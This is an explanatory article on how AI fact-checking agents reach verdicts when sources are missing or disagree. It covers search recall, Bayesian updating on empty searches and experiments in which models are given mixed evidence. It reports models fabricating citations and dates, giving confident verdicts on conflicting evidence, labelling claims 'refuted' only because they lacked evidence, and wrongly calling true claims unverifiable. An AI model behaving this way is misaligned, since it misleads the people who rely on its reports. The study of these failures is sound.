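# How reliable AI fact checks are when sources are missing or disagree

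## How an AI fact check is produced and what its verdicts mean

In an AI fact check, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, judges whether a factual claim is true. Older systems only assigned labels to claims. A fact-checking agent searches for sources, judges the claim against them and writes a verdict with reasons. Reporters can use such agents to check a statement before publication, and analysts can use them to investigate a company or person before a deal, a process called due diligence.

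When the agent finds no source, or finds sources that disagree, it may report that a true claim has no support, or declare a claim true or false when the evidence doesn't settle it. Both errors have ordinary mechanical causes, which we can see by following a single claim from the question to the written verdict.

### From claim to verdict

In an invented example, the claim "Calder Line's ferry failed a hull inspection in May" is true. A port inspector detained the company's ship *Maren* on 14 May 2025 because of corroded plates. Her report, a scanned document in a public register, is the primary source, meaning the original record that later accounts depend on. A regional newspaper ran a short article behind a paywall. The company said in a press release that all its ships hold valid certificates.

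The agent first restates the claim so that someone without the context could check it, for example by adding a year to "May" and naming the ferry. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe a system built on small open models that adds the claim's date, author and web address here. They instruct the model to use only those details, because a small model may invent information when it fills gaps from memory. If the agent wrongly guesses 2024 for the ferry claim, it will search the wrong year in every later step.

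ClaimCheck next has the model write questions about the claim, then turns each into a short search query. The port register files its reports under the names of ships, so a search for "Calder Line failed inspection" may miss a page that mentions only the *Maren*. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), the paper that introduced a widely used benchmark, or standard test set, of real claims, shows how much the wording matters in a small manual check of 20 claims. Google searches based on the claim and on machine-written questions turned up useful evidence for 9 of them. Searches using questions written by human annotators would have found the right evidence for 16. The web was the same in both cases, though the model that wrote the questions was weak by present standards.

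Then the agent retrieves pages. ClaimCheck reads the top five results for each question and drops any page posted or updated after the date of the claim. The agent could miss the inspector's report at this step if the scan contains no machine-readable text, the register page comes sixth in the results, or the port authority has updated the page since the claim. The paywall keeps the agent from reading the newspaper story.

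The model that decides the verdict may not see every page the agent has retrieved, because it reads only selected passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) limited it to eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each. A ranking program chooses the passages by their relevance to the claim, and a line such as "shell plating wasted, vessel detained" may well rank below a press release full of the words "Calder Line", "hull" and "inspection". In ClaimCheck, a language model does part of this screening, and for 28.4% of claims it discarded everything the search had found.

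An AI fact checker can have a relevant source and still label a claim as if it had none. A strict model may treat "detained for corrosion" as not quite the same as "failed an inspection" and decline to decide. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their model, given a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, would not conclude that it was not a horror film. In another case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The model had the decisive sentence and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Their system automatically checks each verdict against the passages behind it. This check found no supporting passage and replaced the verdict with "not enough information".

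Last, the agent writes its summary, where a change of wording can make a lack of evidence look like evidence against the claim. Putta and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model checked the claim that smuggling and illegal crossings had fallen where the United States put up border barriers. The model gave the verdict "refuted", but its stated reason was that it had no evidence for the claim. Similarly, a reader of the ferry check would see "False" at the top and have to work out from the details that no source had contradicted the claim.

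Pavlíček and colleagues traced 90 errors that their system made when it had to search large collections. In 37 of them, the reference evidence, meaning the sources that human annotators had used, was missing from the collection. In 28, the evidence was there but the search did not retrieve it, and in 3 it was dropped at selection. In another 20, the model had material from every reference source but still gave a wrong verdict. The remaining 2 were technical failures. These counts show where the reference evidence was lost, but they do not prove that losing it caused the error, since another source might have served as well. They also come from one small model tested on a few hundred claims, so the proportions may be quite different in a large commercial system.

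### Answering from memory

A chatbot can skip all of this and answer from memory, using patterns learned in training. Its knowledge then stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. A model with a December 2024 cutoff has no information about an inspection in May 2025, but it can still produce a fluent answer about Calder Line based on what people wrote about the company before the cutoff.

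An AI answering from memory can also reach the right verdict but support it with false evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check a claim about the vitamin content of dandelion greens. It correctly judged the claim supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. When an AI searches for its answer, the reader at least has a page to open and check.

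Searching for evidence does not always improve verdicts, though. Putta and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for verdicts on 500 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, and 53.2% matched the benchmark's labels. When the same model judged evidence collected by ClaimCheck, only 39.6% matched. They say the major problem with models not specially trained for the task is that they tend to answer "not enough evidence" when there is enough. A small model they trained on labelled examples reached 62.6% within the same system, and a second paper on the system, also titled *ClaimCheck* (2025), reports 67.0% with web search and OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4o may have scored higher without evidence partly because its training data included published fact checks of the 500 claims, which date from 2020, years before its release. It would not have that help with a claim made last week.

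### Five statements that summaries run together

An agent that cannot confirm the ferry claim might be in any of five quite different positions:

- The evidence contradicts it. "The inspector's report of 14 May 2025 records that the *Maren* passed." This takes a source that is incompatible with the claim; silence is not enough.
- The evidence is mixed. "The newspaper reports that the ship failed on 14 May, but the company states that it passed that day."
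- The pages I read do not settle it. "Two articles confirm that an inspector boarded the *Maren* in May 2025, and neither gives the result."
- I found nothing. "Six searches returned no page about an inspection of a Calder Line ship in May 2025."
- Nobody could settle it from public sources. "The port authority keeps inspection results confidential, and no other public record or witness account reveals this one."

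A claim is "unverifiable" if the sources open to the checker cannot settle it. Only the sentence about confidential results justifies that word, and the agent needs evidence of who keeps the records and whether anyone outside can see them to write that sentence. "I found nothing" describes only the outcome of six searches. What we can infer from that about the ferry depends on search recall, the probability that a search finds a source settling the claim, given that one exists.

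When the evidence is mixed, an agent may take the shortcut of stating that two sources disagree because one of them is old. That may be true, but the agent has to check the dates to know. For example, the *Maren* could have failed on 14 May and received a valid certificate in June after repairs, in which case the newspaper and the press release are both right.

### Where the labels come from

Benchmarks reduce these five positions to two or three labels. The insufficient-evidence verdict means that the evidence at hand does not settle the claim. It came into common use through *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a set of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by copying and altering facts from Wikipedia. *FEVER* has three labels, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". Annotators were to choose "not enough info" when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute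 the claim. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

AVeriTeC, published five years later, used 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and evidence from the open web. It kept "supported" and "refuted", renamed the insufficient-evidence label "not enough evidence", and added "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which also covers claims that are literally true but mislead by omission. The guidelines apply "not enough evidence" both when a source argues that suitable evidence cannot be found and when the collected evidence leaves part of the claim open, so the label does not distinguish claims that nobody could settle from claims that the pages consulted do not settle.

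These labels describe how a claim stands against a given set of evidence under given rules, not whether it is true. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" appears in the instructions for both benchmarks, FEVER and AVeriTeC. Under FEVER's rules, a sentence calling her a Colombian singer leaves the claim at "not enough info", since people can hold two citizenships. Under AVeriTeC's rules, an annotator may mark it "refuted", because so much has been written about her that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. The label can also depend on how long annotators search. Thorne and colleagues advised FEVER's annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, and AVeriTeC's annotators could give their verdict once ten minutes had passed without enough evidence.

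A claim that one collection of sources leaves open may be easy to settle with another. In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) examined 150 FEVER claims labelled "not enough info" for which their own system had found evidence. In over 70% of cases, at least one of two human annotators judged that evidence sufficient. This figure is not an error rate for FEVER, because the sample included only claims for which the system had found evidence, and the researchers had instructed the model not to answer that evidence was lacking at the web-search stage.

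Researchers disagree on how to label a claim when a search finds no evidence for or against it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its checking model never to answer "refuted" merely because the evidence does not address the claim. The study warns that without this rule, a careless judge overcounts false claims. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It labels a sales figure "unverified" if the figure appears nowhere in the source documents, but it labels the statement that a company did not disclose its sales growth "refuted" because the filing does disclose it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), by contrast, also uses "refute" when a thorough search finds no support.

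AVeriTeC takes a middle course, which seems the most sensible of the three. It counts missing evidence against a claim only where a true claim would have left a trace. One of its examples is a report that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown. If the government's usual channels carry its other announcements but not this one, "refuted" is fair. If those channels don't publish in English and the annotator searched only in English, the right label is "not enough evidence".

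### Two opposite errors

A verdict can understate or overstate what the available sources establish. A false "unverifiable" verdict is a finding that a claim is unsupported or impossible to check when available sources settle it. Factually, a website of AI-written fact checks, made this error in articles about true reports. Overcommitment is a verdict of "true" or "false" when the evidence is missing or mixed.

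| What available sources establish | Verdict: "true" | Verdict: "false" | Verdict: "unsupported" or "cannot be checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct | Wrong way round | False "unverifiable" verdict |
| The claim is false | Wrong way round | Correct | False "unverifiable" verdict |
| Evidence is missing or mixed | Overcommitment | Overcommitment | Correct to leave it open |

The right-hand column makes fewer distinctions than the five statements. An agent that missed the inspector's report and writes "the pages I read do not settle it" is right about those pages, although the check as a whole has failed. Writing "this claim cannot be verified" instead would add a false claim. Where evidence really is missing, abstention (declining to give a true-or-false verdict) is right, but "unverifiable" may still be too strong.

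Overcommitment is harder to notice because the verdict often happens to be right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the annotated evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. A small model still reached a decision on 43 of them. Across the test's four set-ups, 63% to 81% of such decisions matched the benchmark's label.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two errors. Pavlíček and colleagues report 65.0% for their system on 100 AVeriTeC claims, where the annotators' evidence was easy to retrieve, and 62.0% on 100 FEVER claims, where the system had to search all of Wikipedia. The scores are similar, but the errors are different. On AVeriTeC, 23 of the 35 errors were insufficient-evidence verdicts on claims that the benchmark marks as supported or refuted. On FEVER, 28 of the 38 errors were on claims marked "not enough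 information", nearly all of which the system had judged supported or refuted. Some of those FEVER verdicts may have been well founded, since nobody checked the passages behind them. Still, instructing the model to choose supported or refuted more readily would probably reduce the AVeriTeC errors and make the FEVER errors worse.

The mix of claims in a test also distorts the figure. Of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, 66 were labeled "refuted", so a program that answered "refuted" every time would score 66%, one point more than the system. It would never issue a false "unverifiable" verdict, but it would overcommit whenever the evidence was missing or mixed. On balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers within each label, that program would score 25%, against 57.6% for the system. Telling which of the two errors a system makes still requires the count in each cell of the table.

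## What a failed search or a disagreement between sources justifies

A fact-checking agent still has to write a verdict when its search finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, lets us calculate how strongly the failed search counts against the claim at a given search recall.

### How far an empty search lowers the probability

Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims like the one about the Calder Line ferry, and half of them are true. For simplicity, assume that every true claim has a public source that settles it, and that the search never returns a page that wrongly supports a false claim. With a search recall of 0.95, the agent finds sources for 475 of the 500 true claims. It finds nothing for the other 25 or for the 500 false ones, so a claim with an empty search has a probability of 25/525, or about 0.05, of being true. With a recall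 of 0.3, the agent finds sources for only 150 true claims, and 350 of the remaining 850 claims are true. An empty search then lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 0.5 to 0.41, which is very weak evidence against it.

In general, if *p* is the probability before the search (the prior) and *r* is the recall, then

P(true, given that nothing was found) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

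| Probability before the search | After an empty search, recall 0.3 | Recall 0.7 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The bottom row might describe a report in a newspaper with a good record. Such a report still has nearly a one in three chance of being true after an excellent search finds no second source. A poor search that finds none barely lowers the probability that the report is true.

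An agent rarely knows its own recall, but rough estimates from the small AVeriTeC check of 20 claims are 0.45 for machine-written queries and 0.8 for human-written questions. With those values, an empty search lowers the probability that an even-odds claim is true from 0.5 to 0.35 for machine-written queries and to 0.17 for human-written questions.

Searching again helps only if the new searches could find what the earlier ones missed. Three independent searches with a recall of 0.3 all miss a true claim with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, which lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 0.26. It would take nine such searches to bring it below 0.05. But if the port register files reports under ships' names and all three queries name only the company, the second and third searches fail for the same reason as the first, and the probability stays at 0.41. The same happens when three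 agents all rely on one search engine whose index lacks the relevant reports. Most real searches fall between these cases, so a long list of queries can make a fact check look more thorough than it was.

The formula also assumes that a false claim leaves nothing to find, which is often untrue. The port register publishes both passes and failures, so if we already know that an inspector boarded the *Maren* and the only question is the result, an empty search is equally likely after either. It may reveal a problem with the search, but the probability stays at 0.5 however good the recall is.

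False finds, by contrast, make an empty search weaker evidence against a claim, because searches for false claims no longer always come up empty. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) mentions an example in a note: in December 2012 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* prematurely published an obituary of the elder George Bush online. If one false claim in ten attracts a page that wrongly supports it, an empty search at recall 0.3 leaves the claim's probability at 0.44 instead of 0.41.

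### When silence is evidence

Logic textbooks call the argument from ignorance (nobody has shown that a claim is true, so it is false) a fallacy, though they often admit exceptions. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain what makes the exceptions good arguments.

In papers from 2004 and 2006, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn applied Bayes' rule to arguments from ignorance, such as calling a drug safe because tests have shown no toxic effects. That argument is weak after a single test and strong after fifty good ones, although its logical form is the same. On this view, there is no special rule for missing evidence. A negative conclusion is acceptable when its prior probability, the number of tests and their sensitivity together make it probable enough.

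Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, asks in a 2009 paper how probable it is that a search would find nothing under each of two rival hypotheses. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived, but few animals fossilise and palaeontologists find few of the fossils. They would probably find no intermediate fossil even if the species did share an ancestor, so finding none is only slight evidence against a shared ancestor, whereas finding one would be strong evidence for it. Sober also points out that if small fish slip through a net, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the lake holds small ones. Similarly, if the inspector's report would exist online only as a scan and a search engine cannot read scans, failing to find it is no evidence about whether it exists. On Sober's account, finding nothing is evidence against a claim whenever the search could have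 found something, but that evidence may be very weak, and it doesn't settle whether to believe the claim is false.

Sanford Goldberg's work is closest to the fact checker's situation, because he writes about news. The thought he examines is the title of his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, gives everyday cases: you know that no world war is under way, and that Lionel Messi has not signed for Real Madrid, because you would have heard. In a 2010 book, Goldberg set out five conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient for such a belief to count as knowledge, if it is true. In plain terms, and as Palermos summarises them:

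- There is some group in the community that tends to report on matters of this kind.
- The group is reliable at finding out such facts and publishing them.
- It has had enough time to do so.
- The person has in fact come across no such report.
- The person would have come across a report if the group had published one.

An empty search shows only that the agent has not come across a report. The other four conditions are about the world and the agent's access to it, and they correspond to factors in the probability that the search would have succeeded. Suppose half of all failed ferry inspections reach a public source, four in five of those have done so by the time of the search, and the agent can find and read half of the ones then available. The agent then has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of finding a true claim confirmed, and an empty search lowers the probability of the ferry claim from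 0.5 to 0.44.

Goldberg's newspaper column *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes how people get the reasoning wrong. He mentioned to a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had in fact fallen, but news organisations had given the fall little coverage. Goldberg contrasts this with a fan who worries that a team will trade its star player and, seeing no news of a trade, concludes that it hasn't happened yet. The fan is reasonable, because many reporters follow star players and would report a trade.

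Pedersen and Kallestrup draw a stronger conclusion for well-covered subjects. Suppose that, for nearly every statement in some field, a source gives you evidence for it if and only if it is true. You will then nearly always have evidence either for a statement or for its denial, so if you lack good evidence that it is true, you have good evidence that it is false. They agree that the news must also spread beyond whoever first picks it up, as when a reporter informs an agency, which informs a national paper. This argument works well for a complete list. If a port authority publishes every detention within a week and the agent has read the whole list for May, the absence of the *Maren* is close to proof that no inspector detained her. The argument fails for the open web, where a searcher may well find no evidence either way for most minor events.

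Palermos objects to Goldberg that a belief based on media silence depends on the individual's skill at judging what the media would cover, which undercuts the idea that its justification is social. Goldberg answers that two people with the same mental states can differ in reliability because one of them lives where coverage is better. Both points seem right for an AI fact checker, but the second is more worrying. An agent can run the same search routine on a cabinet resignation and a harbour inspection, write the same sentence after each, and be justified only in the first case, where coverage is more reliable. It has to judge how likely the media were to cover an event before it interprets a lack of reports.

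Local events often lack reliable coverage. A small port may have no reporter, and the regional paper may print one story in ten. An agent can reasonably conclude that an event didn't happen only if it has checked a record that would contain the event, such as the register, and not just the news. The lack of national coverage of an event at a small ferry company is almost no evidence against it on any of the three accounts.

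A failed search for a very recent event means little until sources have had time to report it. If the register takes ten working days to post a report, a search on 16 May for an inspection on 14 May was bound to fail, and the agent should say when it searched and when a result could be expected. If the report were still missing at the end of June, that would be considerable evidence against the claim. The right waiting period depends on the claim, since the major news agencies might need only an hour to report a plane crash.

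A search can fail because an article is behind a paywall or in another language. The regional newspaper did report on the *Maren*, so an agent that could not open the article can't treat the lack of a report as evidence against the claim. It may even have seen a headline, which is weak evidence for the claim. Searching in English for an event in rural Portugal is like using Sober's fishing net, because the search would have found nothing whether or not the event took place. The agent can draw a conclusion only after searching in Portuguese, with the local names, in outlets or records that cover the place.

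### When to withhold a verdict

At a probability of 0.41, the ferry claim is more likely false than true, but the agent must still decide whether to print "false" or leave the matter open. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, traces the standard way of deciding to a 1957 rule by Chow for machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one and *c* for abstaining. If the most probable answer has probability *m*, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *m*, so abstaining has the lower penalty when *m* is below 1 − *c*.

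Say a newsroom decides that leaving a verdict open, so that a reporter has to phone the port, is a fifth as bad as getting it wrong. Then *c* is 0.2, and the agent should call a claim true or false only if it is at least 80% sure. After an empty search with recall 0.3, the probability that the claim is false is 0.59, so the agent leaves the verdict open. With recall 0.95, the probability is 0.95, and the agent may write "false".

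The simple version treats both wrong verdicts as equally bad. An analyst who is about to lend money to Calder Line might accept a few false alarms to avoid missing one real failure, and would need different thresholds for "true" and "false". The rule also depends on an accurate starting probability. An agent that estimates its recall at 0.95 when it is actually 0.3 will publish "false" with unjustified confidence.

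Xu points to a kind of case that a confidence threshold cannot catch. The evidence attached to the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen) contains a general refutation for healthy people and a reservation about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of language models read both and answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Chow's rule would accept that answer, even though the evidence supports both sides, which is a reason to withhold a verdict. A well-calibrated model might have been less confident, but the problem may lie in the claim itself, because it is true of some people and false of most, and a single probability cannot express that.

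### Why test scores favour guessing

Chow's rule recommends abstaining whenever the evidence is poor enough, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model gets the highest average score by always answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up details.

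"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model at that stage will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Facts about a small ferry company are probably of this sort. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but scores that punish such admissions work against it. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

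"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including the scoring rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If *t* is 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points. A mistake therefore scores 5 points less than a correct answer and an abstention scores 1 point less, so abstaining is a fifth as bad as being wrong. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with the newsroom's *c* of 0.2.

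Fact-checking benchmarks don't fit the argument exactly, because "not enough evidence" earns the point whenever the annotators chose it. Under plain accuracy scoring, a model does best by choosing the label most likely to match theirs. A model that assigns 40% to "refuted", 35% to "supported" and 25% to "not enough evidence" should choose "refuted", even though that verdict is more likely wrong than right by its own estimate. The incentive to guess remains, but it depends on how common each label is. Xu mentions Kalai and colleagues' account as a possible reason why models use both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" too rarely, but adds that the study does not test it, since outsiders cannot observe the incentives in training.

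Other measurements fit the prediction that models abstain too little. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the gap is too small to identify the guesses. The same study included questions that left out what they referred to, much as "a hull inspection in May" leaves out the year. The models attempted 471 answers to such questions and stated their assumption or noted the missing context in 27. These results describe the models' behaviour but don't show that test scores cause it, because another cause would produce much the same results.

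*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside the scoring account. One is based on a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The other explanation is that people rate answers during one stage of training, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

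This explains why a model would overcommit, but not why it would wrongly call a claim "unverifiable," an error that Putta and colleagues reported. That error has several plausible explanations, all of them hypotheses.

The simplest explanation for an agent wrongly doubting a claim is that it overrates its search. It treats a recall of 0.3 as if it were 0.95 and reports a failure to find evidence as if no evidence existed. This can happen even if the model isn't cautious. Alternatively, the instructions may make it cautious. Developers who want to stop a model from inventing facts tell it to rely only on the supplied passages, and a model that follows this too literally will reject a passage that differs from the claim in wording. A model may also have learnt from human ratings that a reserved answer about an accusation or a breaking story is safer than a plain one. Its tendency to agree with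 users could have a similar effect when the question already expresses doubt, as in "Is this report fake?"

The last possible source for the prior is the model's memory, which may make an event after the knowledge cutoff seem improbable. If the model gives the claim a prior of 0.1, a failed search with a recall of only 0.3 lowers the probability to about 0.07. The Bayesian update is correct, but because the prior was wrong, the result would seem to justify dismissing a true report that the search had little chance of finding.

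Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the agent overestimates how thorough its search was, giving it the page that settles the claim should fix the error. If strict instructions cause the error, it should persist even when the agent has that page, but become less common when the instructions change. If memory is the cause, the error should be more common for events after the cutoff than for equally well-documented events before it. More than one of these causes may affect the same system.

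### Whether the older source is out of date

When an agent finds sources that disagree, it needs grounds for preferring one. Xu lists source quality, time, scope and additional evidence as things that can justify settling a conflict in one direction. Different dates alone don't show that the older source is outdated, because they are compatible with almost any reason for the disagreement. The outdated-data explanation is true only if the older figure was correct when it was recorded, the world changed afterwards, and the newer figure is correct now, and any of these could be false. Time is still the most tempting ground, because nearly every pair of sources has different dates and an agent can offer this explanation without looking anything up.

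Two sources may disagree because they count different things, because one of them contains an error, or because someone misstated the facts, deliberately or not. An agent should ask what each explanation predicts about a source it has not yet read.

Suppose Calder Line tells a lender in October 2026 that it has 480 staff, but its filing for December 2024 gives 310. The company may have grown since the filing. It may be counting crew employed by an outside agency, while the filing covers only the company's own payroll. Or it may be overstating its size. An analyst initially gives these explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then she finds a second filing, for June 2026, which gives 315.

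A June figure of 315 is very surprising if the growth story is true, because the company would have added five people in eighteen months and then 165 in the next four, an increase of more than half. The analyst puts the chance of seeing a figure like that at 0.02 under the growth story. She puts it at 0.6 under each of the other two explanations, since both imply a flat payroll. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each explanation's prior by the corresponding chance and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

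| Explanation | Before the June filing | Chance of a June figure like 315 | Product | After the June filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 figure is outdated | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3% |
| The figures have different scope | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 58% |
| The company overstates its staff | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 39% |

The June filing alone has nearly ruled out outdated data, the explanation that had looked best. This result doesn't depend much on the analyst's first guess. If she had started at 90% for outdated data and divided the rest in the same three-to-two proportion, the filing would still have lowered it to 23%. The result depends more on the likelihood of 0.02. A company that had just bought a rival in August could easily add 165 people in four months, so an analyst who knew of such a purchase would have to use a much higher likelihood.

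The table doesn't include the possibility of a simple error, such as a typing mistake in the 2024 filing. The June figure is also evidence against this explanation, since a one-off mistake would be unlikely to produce nearly the same number as a correct filing eighteen months later.

The June filing does not help the analyst choose between different scope and overstatement. It was equally likely under both explanations, so the odds are still three to two. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 80%, she should not yet write that the company misled the lender or that the difference is a matter of definitions. She can write that two filings eighteen months apart give 310 and 315 employees, that the company claims 480, and that growth since 2024 is an unlikely reason for the difference. To choose between the two remaining explanations, she needs a document whose contents would depend on which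 one is true, such as the contract with the crewing agency or a breakdown of the 480 by employer.

The case also qualifies Xu's distinction between mixed and insufficient evidence. Xu argues that retrieving more can fix insufficient evidence but can't resolve a conflict, because nothing is missing when sources conflict. That holds in a benchmark, where the annotators have fixed the set of evidence. Outside a benchmark, a conflict between two sources is often a sign that a third document exists that would explain it, so an agent that stops at "the sources conflict" may have stopped searching too early.

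## Experiments that give the model incomplete, mixed or dated evidence

When a fact-checking agent gets a claim wrong, the search may have missed the evidence or the model may have misjudged it. Some experiments separate these causes by leaving out the search. Researchers give every model the same preselected passages and ask for a verdict. If the passages settle the claim but the model says they don't, the model has misjudged them. Researchers can also remove the decisive passage, or add a contradictory one, and see whether the verdict changes.

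The passages in these tests are usually short summaries written by human annotators, which are easier to read than web pages. An answer counts as correct if it matches the benchmark's label, but that label is often debatable for claims with mixed evidence.

### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

Xu tested models on 285 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark: 150 labeled "conflicting", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". Each model read the questions and answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected for a claim, then chose one of the four labels. A model overcommitted if it answered "supported" or "refuted" for a claim labeled "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

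Xu first ran a panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) that decided by majority vote, then ran four newer models one at a time.

| Model | Chose a side on 150 claims with conflicting evidence | Chose a side on 35 claims with insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
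| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

Xu describes overcommitment on claims with conflicting evidence and on claims with insufficient evidence as comparable for every model. That fits the results for the panel and Mistral Small 4, but GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 44 of the 150 conflicting claims and only 3 of the 35 insufficient ones. All the percentages for the insufficient group are imprecise because it has so few claims.

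The instructions made overcommitment less likely. They listed four situations that call for "conflicting", told the model not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all ending in "conflicting". When Xu cut the instructions down to the four labels and a short explanation of each, the four single models chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The paper reports in one passage that the longer instructions produce more false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims than the short version, and in another that they produce fewer.

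However, Xu turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it. A model that reasons at length before answering might do better.

Leaving out the "conflicting" label had the largest effect. When the only options were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", a single model labelled 84% of the conflicting claims as either supported or refuted, and the panel did so for 89%. A fact-checking product with those three labels would probably hide most disagreements between its sources.

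Majority voting also hid some dissent. Of the 27 panel errors for which all three votes are available, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, two models outvoted one that had declined to choose a side. Xu also tried a rule that labels a claim "conflicting" if even one model votes that way. The panel then chose a side on only 10% of the conflicting claims, but its correct verdicts on the 100 one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67.

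The panel's confidence of 0.96 on the face-mask claim was only slightly unusual. Its average confidence was at least 0.85 in 24 of its 28 errors on conflicting claims. Mean confidence was 0.90 for these errors and 0.93 for correct verdicts on one-sided claims, so a confidence threshold that blocked most of the errors would also block many correct verdicts.

### Whether the models noticed the conflict

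A model that picks a side may have missed the opposing evidence, or detected it and picked a side anyway. To find out which, Xu gave each model the same claims and evidence again in a new session, without mentioning verdicts or the model's earlier answer. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra had chosen one side on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, but it later found both sides in 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, the models reported two sides in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively, so they were not just agreeing with the question.

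This result holds for two of the four models. Xu decided in advance to trust the test only if a model found both sides in at least 70% of the claims it had itself labelled "conflicting". The other two models did so for 56% and 54% of those claims.

Asking about two sides directs a model's attention to them, so the test shows that these models could recognise the conflict, but not that they did so while choosing a verdict. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received its own list along with the evidence and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33, and its list included evidence against that side for 23 of them.

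Making the list reduced overcommitment in three of the four models but did not always improve their judgement. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly labelled 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting". It had mostly become more likely to use that label. Only gpt-oss-120b improved on the conflicting claims without getting measurably worse on the others.

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels, which Xu tried and failed to confirm. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well on verdicts overall, but the benchmark's paper gives no separate agreement figure for this label. In a trial of 20 claims, two reviewers using the same written rules gave the same label to 10. One reviewer thought three claims should stay unresolved, and the other thought two different ones should. Xu never completed the full review.

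One of the panel's errors shows why the reviewers might disagree. The claim was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, nobody can be arrested for waving the flag, but police in Northern Ireland treat loyalist flags put up in mixed areas as a public-order matter. The panel answered "refuted", as many human fact-checkers probably would. The 18.7% may therefore include some reasonable verdicts, although the helpful instructions lower the figure.

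Small differences between models mean little here. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same instructions and claims, and the verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims that could be compared. The model chose a side on 48% of the claims with conflicting evidence through one service and 39% through the other.

### Deciding when the evidence has been taken away

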